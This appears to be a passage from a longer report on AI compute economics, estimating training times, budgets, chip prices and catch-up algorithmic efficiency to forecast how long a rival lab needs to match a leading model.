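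### From operations to days

Once a forecaster has a figure for C, the training time is

T = C / (number of chips × peak speed × utilisation)

Zhang and colleagues report that Meta's 992 chips reached up to 147 trillion operations per second each while training OPT-175B, or 47% of their peak speed. At that rate, 3.15 × 10²³ operations take 2.16 million seconds, or 25 days, but the run took about two months.

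Hardware failures account for much of the difference. At each manual restart, the team had to find and remove the faulty machines, and it lost any training done since the last saved copy of the model. It replaced more than 100 machines in two months, in a cluster that had only 124 at a time if each machine had the usual eight chips. There were at least 105 manual and automatic restarts, which would explain all 35 missing days if each delayed training by about eight hours.

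That seems long for an automatic restart. The run also lost time because the team repeated part of the training whenever the model's error diverged, and because it tried a training algorithm, the one it later abandoned. The 147 trillion was a maximum, and a software update sped up training partway through, so the chips must have been slower before it.

Some of the gap may come from how speed is measured. To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results and calculate them again later, and some measures of speed include this repeated work. Google's PaLM, for instance, had a utilisation of 57.8% with the repeated work counted and 46.2% without it. If Meta's figure includes repeated work, the ideal time could be as long as 33 days.

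Over the two months, Meta's chips did useful work at an average of about 20% of their peak speed. An experienced lab today would probably lose less time, since it can learn from Meta's logbook and use better tools. But a forecaster who takes the best speed from a paper and assumes the run never stops will underestimate the training time.

The formula also shows why a lab with few chips can't simply train for longer. Suppose a leader trains for 90 days on 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, each with a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second, at 35% utilisation. That comes to 2.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A rival with 10,000 of the same chips would need 900 days. Epoch AI argues that runs of more than about nine months don't make economic sense, in part because a lab that starts later can use better chips and methods. In nine months, the rival could complete only 30% of the leader's computation. To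 match the model in less than 900 days, it needs more chips or a method that uses less compute.

Epoch AI found that the training time of leading language models had grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020, and expected it to reach the nine-month limit around 2027, with a 90% interval of 2025 to 2029. The closer the leader's run is to nine months, the less a rival can make up for a smaller cluster by training for longer.

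### What a given budget can train

A rival that rents its chips may start from a sum of money. Cottier's study of GPT-3's followers includes a formula for how much training compute a budget can buy. He uses these quantities:

- B, the project's total budget for compute
- K, the experiment multiplier, which is total compute divided by the compute of the final run
- r, the list price of one operation on a chip running at peak speed
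- D, the fraction of the list price that the lab pays (D here stands for discount and has nothing to do with tokens)
- U, utilisation

An operation at peak speed costs the lab r × D. Because the chips only reach a fraction U of that speed, an operation really costs r × D / U. The final run needs Q operations, and the whole project costs K times as much as the final run, so B = K × Q × r × D / U. Rearranged, this gives

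Q = B × U / (K × D × r)

Cottier used Google Cloud's 2022 price for an A100, $2.92 an hour, or about $0.0026 per 10¹⁵ operations at peak speed. He then asked what a lab would have to achieve to train a model of GPT-3's size on different budgets.

| Budget | U | K | D | Affordable training compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 0.5 | 2 | 0.3 | 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP |
| $3 million | 0.4 | 4 | 0.35 | 3.3 × 10²³ FLOP |
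| $10 million | 0.3 | 5 | 0.63 | 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP |

All three are just enough for GPT-3. For the first row, a lab would have to run its chips at half their peak speed, spend no more on experiments than on the final run, and own its hardware, which Cottier treats as a 70% discount. He thought only the top labs could do this. In the last row, the lab can waste more and rent its chips with a one-year commitment, which Google discounted by 37%. He thought four people with a combined two years' experience with billion-parameter models could manage that if someone funded them. The middle row might suit a startup with $10 million in capital and four engineers who had each spent at least a year on such models.

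A budget determines the number of chip-hours, and the length of the run depends on how many chips the lab can use at once. In the $10 million case, the final run gets about 1.1 million chip-hours. On 1,000 chips it would take 45 days, and on 100 chips well over a year.

### Can talent replace money?

Cottier's cases suggest that a very good team can do with $1 million what a weaker one does with $10 million. What he calls the "talent factor", U / (K × D), is almost nine times higher in the first case than in the last. Better utilisation accounts for a factor of 1.7, fewer experiments for 2.5 and cheaper chips for 2.1.

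The last of these has little to do with talent. A lab gets its chips at 30% of the list price because it has already spent millions on a cluster. Cottier admits that the link to talent is the least direct of the three, but justifies it on the grounds that the most talented teams tend to work at labs with their own hardware. Without the cheaper chips, skill would reduce the budget from $10 million to about $2.4 million, still a large saving but much less than tenfold.

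Cottier also doubted that utilisation rises in proportion to a team's experience, and he noted that the formula omits the time a project takes and the difficulty of assembling a team. He was 70% confident that the formula's implications were broadly right, allowing for an error of up to a factor of two in the budget and the talent required.

EleutherAI's volunteers don't fit the model well. Two people did most of the work on GPT-NeoX-20B, yet the team reached 38% utilisation and used only about a third of its compute for preparation, which makes K about 1.5. By these measures, the team did better than the startup in the middle row. But it had already trained several smaller models, and its figures exclude that compute. K therefore depends on what counts as the start of the project.

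### What GPT-3 and OPT-175B cost

Cottier estimated the compute costs of both projects, with 90% intervals:

| | GPT-3 | OPT-175B |
|---|---|---|
| Final training run | $12 million ($5–33 million) | $1.7 million ($1.5–2.3 million) |
| Total, with experiments and failures | $49 million ($15–130 million) | $6 million ($4–10 million) |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |
| Time from project start to trained model | 92 days | 78 days |

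Meta's final run was cheaper mainly because the A100 could do up to six times as much work per dollar as the V100 that OpenAI had used. As a rough check, 992 chips running for 25 days at $2.92 per chip per hour cost $1.7 million, which matches Cottier's figure. An owner paying 30% of that rate for two months would spend about $1.3 million, so the wasted time and the lower rate roughly cancel out.

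The totals are much less certain than the final runs because they depend on Cottier's guess that a project uses three times as much compute as its final run, with an interval of two to five. He based this on intuition and the opinion of one researcher at an industry lab. The researcher thought that preparation almost certainly takes at least half the compute, and could take ten times as much as the final run if a team was learning from scratch. Cottier's totals are closer to four times the final run, presumably because the intervals extend further upwards than downwards.

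Zhang and colleagues at Meta estimated that the whole project, including experiments, smaller models and downtime, emitted roughly twice as much carbon as training the final model. If the same ratio applies to money, OPT-175B cost about $3.4 million, which is below Cottier's interval. Meta had GPT-3's published settings to work from, which would explain why it needed fewer experiments than OpenAI.

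### The experiment multiplier in 2026

More recent evidence suggests much higher multipliers. Denain and Wu found what share of research computing went to final runs, and their figures imply a K of about 10 for OpenAI, 8 for Z.ai and 4.4 for MiniMax. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024, of which about $500 million went to final runs.

These figures aren't directly comparable with Cottier's. They cover all of a company's research in a year, while Cottier's K covers a single project. They also measure spending, and chips tend to sit idle more during experiments than during a final run. Suppose a lab spends four dollars on experiments for every dollar on the final run, but its experiments use the chips half as efficiently. K is then 3 in operations but 5 in dollars, which is the figure to use in a budget calculation.

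OpenAI's high multiplier is also hard to reconcile with the idea that talented teams need fewer experiments. Its researchers are surely among the best, but they are trying things that nobody has done before. K probably depends at least as much on what a lab is attempting as on how good the lab is. Cottier's range of 2 to 5 still seems reasonable for a team copying a well-described model, but a company that has to keep up with the leaders every year probably needs a K between 4 and 10.

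### Chip prices in 2026

Epoch AI calculates that the performance a dollar buys in new chips rose by about 49% a year from 2023 to 2025, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. The increase was only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly 100% a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) gives a slower long-run trend, with performance per dollar doubling every two and a half years since the early 2010s, or about 32% a year.

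Renters haven't benefited in the same way. The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand* reports that renting Nvidia's B300, a recent Blackwell chip, cost $7.19 an hour in November 2026, up from $4.55 a year earlier. A rival that set its rental budget in 2025, expecting prices to fall, would now get about a third less computing for its money than it would have then.

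At the end of October the price had been even higher, at $7.72. It fell partly because data centres in Asia expected new American rules to stop them from renting to Chinese companies and began offering their spare capacity to American ones. A Chinese lab may therefore have less access to these chips just as the market price drops.

What a lab pays also depends a great deal on where it rents. These are some prices for an hour on an H100 in October 2026:

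- $2.74 in actual transactions with smaller cloud companies, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026)
- $3.53 as the median of 36 advertised prices, from the same article
- $4.50 at the cloud company Nebius, up from $3.85, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*
- $6.88 at Amazon without a commitment, according to IntuitionLabs, a consultancy

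Cottier's r was $0.0026 per 10¹⁵ operations in 2022. At today's median advertised price, it would be about $0.0010. But Cottier took his price from one of the largest cloud companies, so Amazon's price is a closer comparison. At that price r is $0.0019, about a quarter lower than in 2022.

A lab that buys servers to avoid rising rents can still face price increases. An article in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, *ارتفاع كبير في أسعار خوادم الذكاء الاصطناعي*, describes sellers of AI servers who raised prices by 25–30%, and sometimes by 45%, months after customers had signed contracts.

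Together, these inputs make a large difference. Here is what $100 million would buy on H100s:

| Price per chip-hour | K | Utilisation | Final training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2.74 | 5 | 35% | 9.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| $2.74 | 10 | 35% | 4.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| $6.88 | 5 | 35% | 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| $6.88 | 10 | 15% | 0.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP |

The first lab could train a model with more than twice the compute of DeepSeek-R1, and the last could use only a fifth as much as R1 did. The utilisation figures are the ends of the range that Denain and Wu assume for pre-training on the H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections. They assume much lower utilisation for reinforcement learning, 5–20% in their main text and 1–10% in their appendix. A lab training a reasoning model would therefore get fewer operations from its budget than the table suggests.

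### How large the budgets have become

A forecast also needs a recent figure for B. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. At that rate of growth, a year-old budget figure is too low by about a factor of four.

Only a small part of a company's money goes to final training runs. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent about $9.7 billion in 2025, including $4.1 billion on training its models. If final runs took up between 9.6% and 22.6% of that training spending, as at the three companies Denain and Wu studied, they accounted for about 4–10% of total spending. At that rate, a rival that raises $1 billion might put $40–100 million into final runs. This estimate is rough because it combines figures from different companies.

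Buying a large cluster costs far more than renting one for a single run. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) estimates that xAI's Colossus, the most powerful AI cluster in March 2025, had $7 billion of hardware and needed about 300 megawatts of power. If the trend continues, the largest cluster in June 2030 would have 2 million chips, cost $200 billion and need 9 gigawatts. Even a rival with enough money may not be able to buy chips quickly, because the makers of chips and their memory can't keep up with demand.

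### Why DeepSeek-V3's price is not what a follower would pay

DeepSeek's technical report on V3, published in December 2024, put the cost of training at about $5.6 million, based on 2.788 million H800 chip-hours at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. Many people took this as the cost of building such a model, and after R1 came out a month later, investors began to doubt that AI companies needed so many expensive chips. Epoch AI thinks many of the claims about R1's low cost are overstated.

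The figure is plausible for what it covers. At an H800's usual peak speed, 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations in 2.788 million chip-hours implies 33% utilisation, which is within Denain and Wu's range. DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic in a faster, less precise format, so its true utilisation was lower. On DeepSeek's 2,048 chips, the run would have taken 57 days.

DeepSeek said in the same report that the figure excluded its earlier research and experiments. If a follower's experiments used as much computing as its final run, it would spend $11 million on computing in total. The total would be about $25 million with MiniMax's multiplier and about $58 million with OpenAI's. A follower that knows what worked for DeepSeek should be nearer the low end, but no one can plan on a K of 1, which would require getting everything right the first time.

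At the October 2026 transaction price for renting an H100, the final run alone would cost $7.6 million. A lab that couldn't rent 2,048 chips for two months would have to buy them. At $28,000 each, Epoch AI's figure for an H100 in 2024, they would cost $57 million, excluding servers, buildings, electricity and staff. The lab could reuse the chips for later models, so only part of that cost belongs to this model, but it would need the full amount before it could start.

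## How fast the compute needed for a known result falls

A rival that can't afford to train a leading model today may be able to train an equally capable one later, even if it learns nothing more from the leader. Cheaper chips and a growing budget let it buy more compute, while better training methods and data reduce how much it needs. The catch-up efficiency gain is the factor by which the training compute needed to match an existing capability falls each year. Published estimates range from about 3 to 60, so the forecast wait for the same rival could be seven months or two years, depending on which estimate is used.

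### GPT-3 for a third of the compute

In March 2022, researchers at DeepMind published a formula for predicting a language model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token. The formula became known as the Chinchilla scaling law, after a model they trained with it:

L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 1.69 is loss that no model can remove. The second term shrinks as the model gets larger, and the third shrinks as it trains on more text.

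GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, has a predicted loss of about 2.00. Its limited size contributes 0.06 of that and its limited training text contributes 0.25, so the model was much too large for the amount of text it was trained on. To find the least compute that would give the same loss, Cottier lowered the compute, which is about 6 × parameters × tokens, until the best possible loss at that compute equalled GPT-3's. He arrived at 15 billion parameters and 1.17 trillion tokens, where size contributes 0.14 and text contributes 0.17. That model needs 1.05 × 10²³ FLOP instead of 3.1 × 10²³.

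Cottier estimated that such a run would cost about $290,000 for a lab with its own hardware, or $960,000 at cloud list prices. EleutherAI had used nearly as much compute to train GPT-NeoX-20B, which it finished two months before the formula came out. EleutherAI would also have needed much more text, because a run that follows the formula uses almost four times as many tokens as GPT-3 did.

The formula predicts loss rather than scores on particular tasks, and Cottier spent less time on this estimate than on his other cost estimates. But Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, found a similar two- to fourfold saving for the largest models of the time. A threefold saving over the 22 months after the GPT-3 paper is about 1.8× a year from this one discovery. A lab can make this correction only once, so further savings must come from elsewhere.

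### Catching up and moving ahead

People use "algorithmic progress" for both the catch-up gain, which is how fast the compute needed for a known result falls, and the frontier gain, which is how much further better methods take the leader with a given amount of compute. Catching up can be faster, since a follower knows that the result is possible and may be able to distil the leader's model.

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, analysed 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, using scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. They attribute 80–90% of the best models' performance to training compute, which rose nearly 5,000-fold between the best early model and the best late one.

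Further down the scale, better methods mattered much more. Among ten major developers, the compute needed for a score of 15% (adjusted for guessing) fell 50-fold. A model had already reached that score by January 2023, so the fall took at most 26 months, a rate of at least 6× a year. When the researchers included small developers, the fall was close to 8,000-fold, which would be about 60× a year over the same 26 months. The rate therefore depends heavily on whether the forecast is for a particular major lab or for any developer.

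### Three ways to estimate the rate

Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated that the compute needed for a language model to reach a given performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This means the same amount of real compute became about 2.7× more effective each year, a figure usually rounded to 3×. They measured how well 231 models from 2012 to 2023 predicted standard collections of text, then fitted a scaling law like Chinchilla's in which each parameter and each token counts for more in later years. The estimate covers only pre-training, so it leaves out labs' later gains from teaching models to reason.

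Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined results from 38 benchmarks into one capability score for each of 179 models. They assumed that capability follows

capability = k × ln(compute) + b

where k is the benefit of more compute and b (not the budget growth introduced below) is the quality of the methods and data. They estimated k from three generations of Meta's Llama models, because models within a generation share the same training recipe and differ mainly in compute. On average k was 0.168, while b rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models. The yearly gain is then e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6×.

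Small errors in k change the estimated gain a lot because k is in an exponent. The gain is 4× a year using k from Llama 2 alone and 20× using k from Llama 3.1. The researchers couldn't explain why Llama 3.1 was so different. Their range is 1× to 50× when they include the uncertainty for each generation.

Aaron Scher used a simpler method in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). He chose a series of thresholds on an index that averages ten benchmarks. For each threshold, he found the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached it with less compute than any before them, and fitted a line to them. The median fall in required compute was 16× a year, and an average weighted toward the thresholds he trusted most was about 60×. He forecast 20× for the following year.

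| Estimate | Period of the models | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 2012–2023 | 3× | 1.8–6.3× (95%) |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Mostly recent models | 6× | 1–50× |
| Scher, median | 2023–2025 | 16× | |
| Scher, weighted mean | 2023–2025 | 60× | |
| Scher, forecast | Next year | 20× | 2–200× (80%) |

Newer estimates still vary widely. Mertens and colleagues estimate that improvements shared by all developers reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.5 between early 2023 and late 2024, or roughly 3.5× a year. That excludes improvements a single company kept to itself. In a 2026 article for Epoch AI, Anson Ho, who worked on both of the papers in the table, gave a best guess of 10× a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×, and joked that his guess could easily change. *The Closing Window* (2026) still cites a range of 3× to 60×.

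Ho also reports a serious criticism of his 2024 paper, which is that its model falsely assumes all labs have equally good methods at any given time. Parker Whitfill argued that this could bias the result in either direction, and that true growth might be as much as nine times slower. None of the estimates fully covers post-training, because companies publish little about the compute they use for it.

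The price of using a model is a poor substitute for these figures. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites price declines of 9× to 900× a year for a fixed capability. For open-weight models, it attributes only about 3.2× to better algorithms. Developers can also make a model cheaper to run by spending more on its training, so a steep fall in price doesn't mean a rival could train the model cheaply.

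### Is 60× too high?

Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, a co-author of the 2025 paper, thought so. In an online discussion with Scher, he first attributed this to two models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3. Many people believe their developers used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods, which would make these models unusually easy to match with less compute. Shah wanted separate estimates for catching up with models like these and for catching up with GPT, Claude or Gemini.

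When Scher reran the analysis without the two models, the weighted mean fell to 44× and the median stayed at 16×. Shah accepted that his claim was wrong, but he still thought the drop in the mean was large for removing two data points, and he preferred the median. Scher also acknowledged that his data left out many closed models because nobody had good estimates of their compute. OpenAI's o1, for example, may have reached Grok 3's level earlier and with less compute, in which case the line for that level should be less steep.

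Scher found slopes from 1.2× to more than 19,000× a year when he used only the most reliable compute figures. Shah took this range as a sign that the method doesn't work. Scher replied that it showed only that no single number was trustworthy, and that most of the results were still above the 3× he had believed before. The 2025 paper includes a similar exercise, with results from 2× to 400× and a median of 10×, but its researchers put it in an appendix because they considered it unreliable.

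They also gave an example of how the method can go wrong. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute, because OpenAI was more efficient than xAI at the time. Treating that difference as a month's progress would imply a yearly gain of 5¹², or about 240 million×. DeepSeek-R1 poses the same problem, since using a tenth of o1's compute four months later would imply a gain of 1,000× a year.

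Shah's other objections were about the scores. Developers increasingly tune their models for benchmarks, and test questions leak into the training data. Scher agreed that both could inflate his estimate. Newer models also tend to reason at length, which improves their scores but makes each answer more expensive. Scher counted this as real progress, much like the invention of the transformer.

Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B came out seven and a half months after its Qwen2.5-72B and scored higher on the index with an eleventh of the training compute, which implies that the compute needed fell at a rate of about 46× a year. But the newer model also wrote about seven times as much text to answer the index's questions. This extra reasoning can't explain the whole gain, because the two base models were about equally good before any reasoning training.

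Scher's and Shah's predictions showed that they disagreed less than it had seemed. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, released in September 2025, took an estimated 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Scher predicted that within a year someone would match its score with 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP, a 20-fold reduction, and Shah predicted 3 × 10²³, a 13-fold reduction. Shah expected the index to exaggerate real progress, but he too thought that 3× was too low for catching up.

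### Gains that need scale, and gains from data

Even an accurate average rate might not apply to a rival with little compute. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small models and removed one modern improvement at a time to measure how much compute each saved. Together, the improvements they tested reduced the compute needed at that scale by less than 10×, while the trend in the 2024 paper implies a reduction of about 22,000× over roughly the same period.

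They then compared transformers with LSTMs, the kind of network that transformers replaced, at several sizes. The transformer's advantage grew with scale. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times as much to reach a better one. The researchers extended these trends to the compute of 2023 and could account for a total gain of 3,360×. Most of it came from two changes, the switch to transformers (352×) and Chinchilla's better balance of model size and training text (3.7×).

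If they are right, much of the apparent yearly progress came from using two old ideas at ever larger scales. A rival today already uses both, and will gain more from them only if its own runs grow. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which better algorithms stop helping once a lab's compute stops growing. It also notes that labs with fixed compute might look for methods suited to small runs, as academic labs already do.

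The evidence for this is still limited, because the experiments used less than 10¹⁸ FLOP and the conclusions are about models trained with 10²³ FLOP. Anson Ho calculates that the results imply the compute needed falls by about 2.2× a year at that scale, well below his own guess of 10×. He thinks better data explains much of the gap, since labs have replaced raw web pages with carefully filtered and often synthetic text.

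*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 essay, tries to separate these effects using nanochat, a small model that matches OpenAI's GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, and nanochat cost $73 seven years later, a reduction of about 600 times. The essay suggests a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from software tuned to the hardware and 8 from better data. Excluding cheaper hardware, the reduction is about 1.9× a year. The split is a guess by someone who disclaims expertise in training language models, but the total is hard to reconcile with seven years of progress at 20× or 60× a year. Catching up may have become faster recently, or may be faster for newly reached capabilities than for old ones.

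The compute needed may also fall at different rates for different skills. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, used older models to estimate the score a good model can reach with a given amount of pre-training compute, then tested the estimate on newer models. The reachable score hardly changed on four of six tasks, but it kept rising in mathematics. The compute a rival needs to match a model's mathematics may therefore fall much faster than the compute it needs to match everything the model can do.

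A rival without access to the same training data may not benefit from the fall in compute. Nanochat was trained on a public dataset, but companies also pay experts to write material that they keep private.

### How long a rival has to wait

Suppose that matching a model takes R times as much compute as the rival can afford for its final run. The compute required falls by a factor of s each year, the catch-up efficiency gain. The rival's budget in FLOP grows by a factor of b each year, which includes both more money and cheaper chips. After t years, the gap has shrunk from R to R / (s × b)^t. The rival can afford the run when this reaches 1, so

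t = ln(R) / ln(s × b)

If s × b is 1 or less, the gap never closes. With a tenfold gap, the wait in months is:

| s | b = 0.63 | b = 1 | b = 1.5 | b = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 43 | 25 | 18 | 11 |
| 6 | 21 | 15 | 13 | 9 |
| 20 | 11 | 9 | 8 | 6 |
| 60 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 |

A rival whose budget in FLOP stays constant has a b of 1. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) puts the long-run gain in computing per dollar at about 1.5× a year and the growth of investment in hardware at about 2.5× a year. At those rates, a rival with a fixed budget in dollars has a b of about 1.5, and one whose spending grows as fast as investment has a b of about 4. But b can also be less than 1. Rents for Nvidia's B300 chips rose in the year to November 2026, so anyone renting them on a fixed budget had a b of 0.63.

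The wait is most sensitive to s when s is low. When b is 1, going from 3× to 6× shortens it by ten months, while going from 20× to 60× shortens it by less than three. At the high end, the rival will probably spend longer on experiments, training and obtaining chips than on waiting for the compute requirement to fall. Whether the true figure is 3× or 20× therefore matters much more than whether Scher's mean or his median is right. Scher's interval of 2× to 200× gives a wait of between 5 and 40 months for the same b.

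The larger the compute gap, the more the forecast wait depends on how fast the compute needed falls. In the best case, a $100 million budget allowed a final run of 9.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about a thirtieth of what the leader with 100,000 chips used. If b is 1, closing that gap takes 37 months if the compute needed falls 3× a year and 14 months if it falls 20× a year.

These are the times until the rival can start a run as long as the leader's. In the example of a 100-day run and a rival with a tenth as many chips, plain division gave 1,000 days. If the compute needed falls 20× a year, the rival would wait about 280 days and train for 100, a total of 380. At 3× a year, the total would be about 865 days. The rival could cut that to about 735 by accepting a 200-day run, because the compute needed would have to fall only 5× before it started, instead of 10×. At 20× a year, the longer run would not shorten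 the total.

The formula also assumes the rival is as efficient as an average lab, or as the best labs if s comes from a line through the most efficient models. But labs vary widely. Mertens and colleagues found that even within a single company, models near the top of the range used compute 41 times as efficiently as those near the bottom. If efficiency improves 6× a year, that difference equals about two years of progress.

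When forecasters adjust b and s, they can easily count the same improvement twice. If engineers raise utilisation from 40% to 60%, the rival can do 1.5 times as many useful operations for its money. That gain belongs in b, but a developer may well describe it as algorithmic progress. Forecasters who also include it in s will underestimate the wait.

### Predicting lags from past lags

Using a rate like Scher's to predict how long a rival will take is somewhat circular. His lines pass only through models that matched an earlier result with less compute. They leave out labs that tried and failed, and capabilities that nobody has matched yet. The rate therefore measures how fast compute fell in cases where someone caught up, but a forecaster doesn't know whether anyone will.

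The rate already includes much of what determines the lag. If followers distilled the leader's model, copied its published methods or had a training run under way when it was released, their models appeared sooner on the graph and made the line steeper. Adding a separate adjustment for distillation would count it twice. If leaders start to block access to their models' outputs, the old rate will be too high.

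Matching past lags is only weak evidence for a rate. At Scher's rate of 60× a year (57× before rounding), the compute reduction between two Qwen models should have taken 7.1 months, and it took 7.5. He offered this as a sanity check, but both models come from the period he used to fit the rate. A better test would fit the rate to models released before a certain date, then predict which later models match them and when.

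The 3× estimate from 2024 is less circular because it uses all the models in the dataset, not just those that caught up with an earlier one. But its data end in 2023, before reasoning models, and it measures only how well models predict text. A forecaster has to choose between this rate, which mostly avoids the circularity, and one that describes how labs catch up now.

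## What a larger budget buys, and what can offset it

Given a rate, a forecaster can work out when a rival will be able to afford a model as good as the leader's current one. By then the leader will have a better model. Whether the rival gets closer depends on how both labs use their compute in the meantime, and on whether the rival has an advantage that the leader can't also use.

### What a lab does with extra chips

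A lab with more chips can train a larger model, or the same model in less time. But most research computing goes to experiments, where extra chips mainly save time. If a lab wants to test 40 changes to its training recipe, and each test takes three days on 1,000 chips, it needs 120 days with 1,000 chips. With 10,000 chips, it can run ten tests at once and finish in 12 days, unless it needs the result of one test to design the next. A richer lab can also afford to repeat a large run that fails, while the same failure might end a poorer lab's project.

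Richer labs can test ideas at a larger scale, too. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, Josephson (2025) and colleagues at the University of Chicago added well-known improvements to a version of GPT-2 with 165 million parameters and measured how much compute each one saved. Three improvements that work at any size together cut compute by a factor of about 3.5. Multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a model needs, saved no training compute. Developers of much larger models, such as Google's PaLM, still adopted it because memory had become a bottleneck. Josephson reports that the transformer itself cuts compute by a factor of 10 to 50 at large scale. He concludes that labs need a lot of compute to find and confirm the most valuable improvements.

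The researcher Tom Davidson objects that labs can extrapolate from small experiments, and that progress hasn't slowed even though few labs can afford the largest runs. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading lab now takes dozens or hundreds of H100s. But DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 similar chips, so it can run experiments of that size too. A tenfold disadvantage probably means that a company like DeepSeek runs fewer of these experiments, while most university groups can't run them at all.

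Labs also use chips to run AI for their own research, and the developer of the best model gets to use it first. According to Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026), only Anthropic's engineers and some outsiders working on cybersecurity could use its Claude Mythos model in the spring of 2026. Engineers at Google DeepMind reportedly threatened to leave if they had to switch from Claude to Google's own tools.

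### Why a lag can stay the same

A follower can improve quickly for years without getting any closer to the leader. If both labs gain 15 points a year on some capability score and the follower starts 10 points behind, it will still be 10 points behind after a year, a lag of eight months. A new method that adds five points to both labs' scores doesn't change the gap. The gap narrows only if something helps the follower more than the leader.

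Capability tends to rise by a similar amount each time compute doubles, so the capability gap between two labs depends on the ratio of their compute. To keep that ratio constant, a rival has to increase its compute as fast as the leader does. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on compute grows about threefold a year. At that rate, a rival that starts with a tenth of OpenAI's spending and doubles its own every year would be spending less than a twentieth as much as OpenAI after two years.

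The lag in months also depends on how fast the leader improves. If both labs sped up to 20 points a year, the same 10-point gap would be a lag of only six months. The rival would seem to be catching up even though the gap in points had not narrowed. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, although both have improved a lot.

### A tenth of the compute

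In April 2026 Anson Ho of Epoch AI asked whether "compute-poor" labs could make up for having less compute by using it more efficiently. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined, and OpenAI spent even more. Ho considered three ways to compensate: inventing better methods faster than the leaders, copying the leaders' methods, and training on the outputs of the leaders' models. He concluded that efficiency probably isn't enough to make up for having ten times less compute, but he called his evidence limited and did not rule out the possibility.

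DeepSeek-R1 came close to o1 on some benchmarks with perhaps a tenth of the compute. Epoch AI's speculative estimate for o1, 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP against 4 × 10²⁴ for R1, assumes that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o and used relatively little compute for post-training. Even if the estimate is right, R1 shows only that a lab with a tenth of the compute could catch up with one result after OpenAI had demonstrated it. To compete at the frontier, DeepSeek would have to catch up repeatedly and sometimes achieve a new result before its rivals.

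#### Inventing faster

Labs with few chips have a strong reason to be efficient, and Ho adds that a risky idea costs less to try in a small run. In testimony to the US House committee on China in April 2026, Kyle Chan described several efficiency gains that resulted. DeepSeek developed a form of attention that uses less compute and memory, which Z.ai has since adopted. Moonshot, the company behind the Kimi models, designed another that can handle texts of up to a million tokens at much lower cost. DeepSeek-V3's final training run used less than a tenth as many chip-hours as Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, and its chips were less powerful.

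Ho accepts that these labs do good research but doubts that they invent faster than richer ones. Experiments take compute, and some inventions save more compute in larger runs. The biggest recent advances, including modern language models, scaling laws and reasoning models, came from OpenAI and Google. Richer labs can also pay researchers more. By his figures, a junior researcher earns about $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic and $100,000–200,000 at DeepSeek.

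As Ho acknowledges, OpenAI and Google may not have needed much compute to come up with these ideas, so the history is weaker evidence than it looks. Talent is also more evenly spread than compute. More than half of the world's top AI researchers earned their first degree in China, and 80,000 Hours reports that more and more of them are staying there to work. A stronger reason to agree with Ho is that Chinese labs publish many of their methods, while the leading American labs now rarely do. If DeepSeek publishes a way to halve its compute, OpenAI can use it too.

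#### Copying what works

Ho gives three reasons why copying doesn't close the gap. First, he cites economic research in which a firm's market value rose by 2–3% when other firms working on similar technology increased their research spending by 10%, far too little to offset a tenfold gap. This is his weakest evidence, because market value is a poor guide to how quickly a lab can copy a training method, and he acknowledges that the measures aren't directly comparable. His second reason is that copying still takes experiments and a new training run, during which the leader moves on. His third is that rich labs also copy poor ones, and researchers move between them in both directions.

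That last point holds for efficiency tricks but less well for new capabilities, because the leader has nobody ahead of it to copy. Unlike the leader, a lab that is behind can also wait for new datasets and training environments to become much cheaper, which ChinaTalk notes often happens within a few months, and can see from the leader's success what is worth attempting. A source quoted in AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* said that DeepSeek would probably be working on self-driving cars if OpenAI hadn't launched ChatGPT.

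These benefits shrink as the follower catches up, because there is less left to copy. Copying can therefore keep a poorer lab only a few months behind the leader for years without ever letting it catch up completely, which is roughly what has happened.

### Training on the leader's outputs

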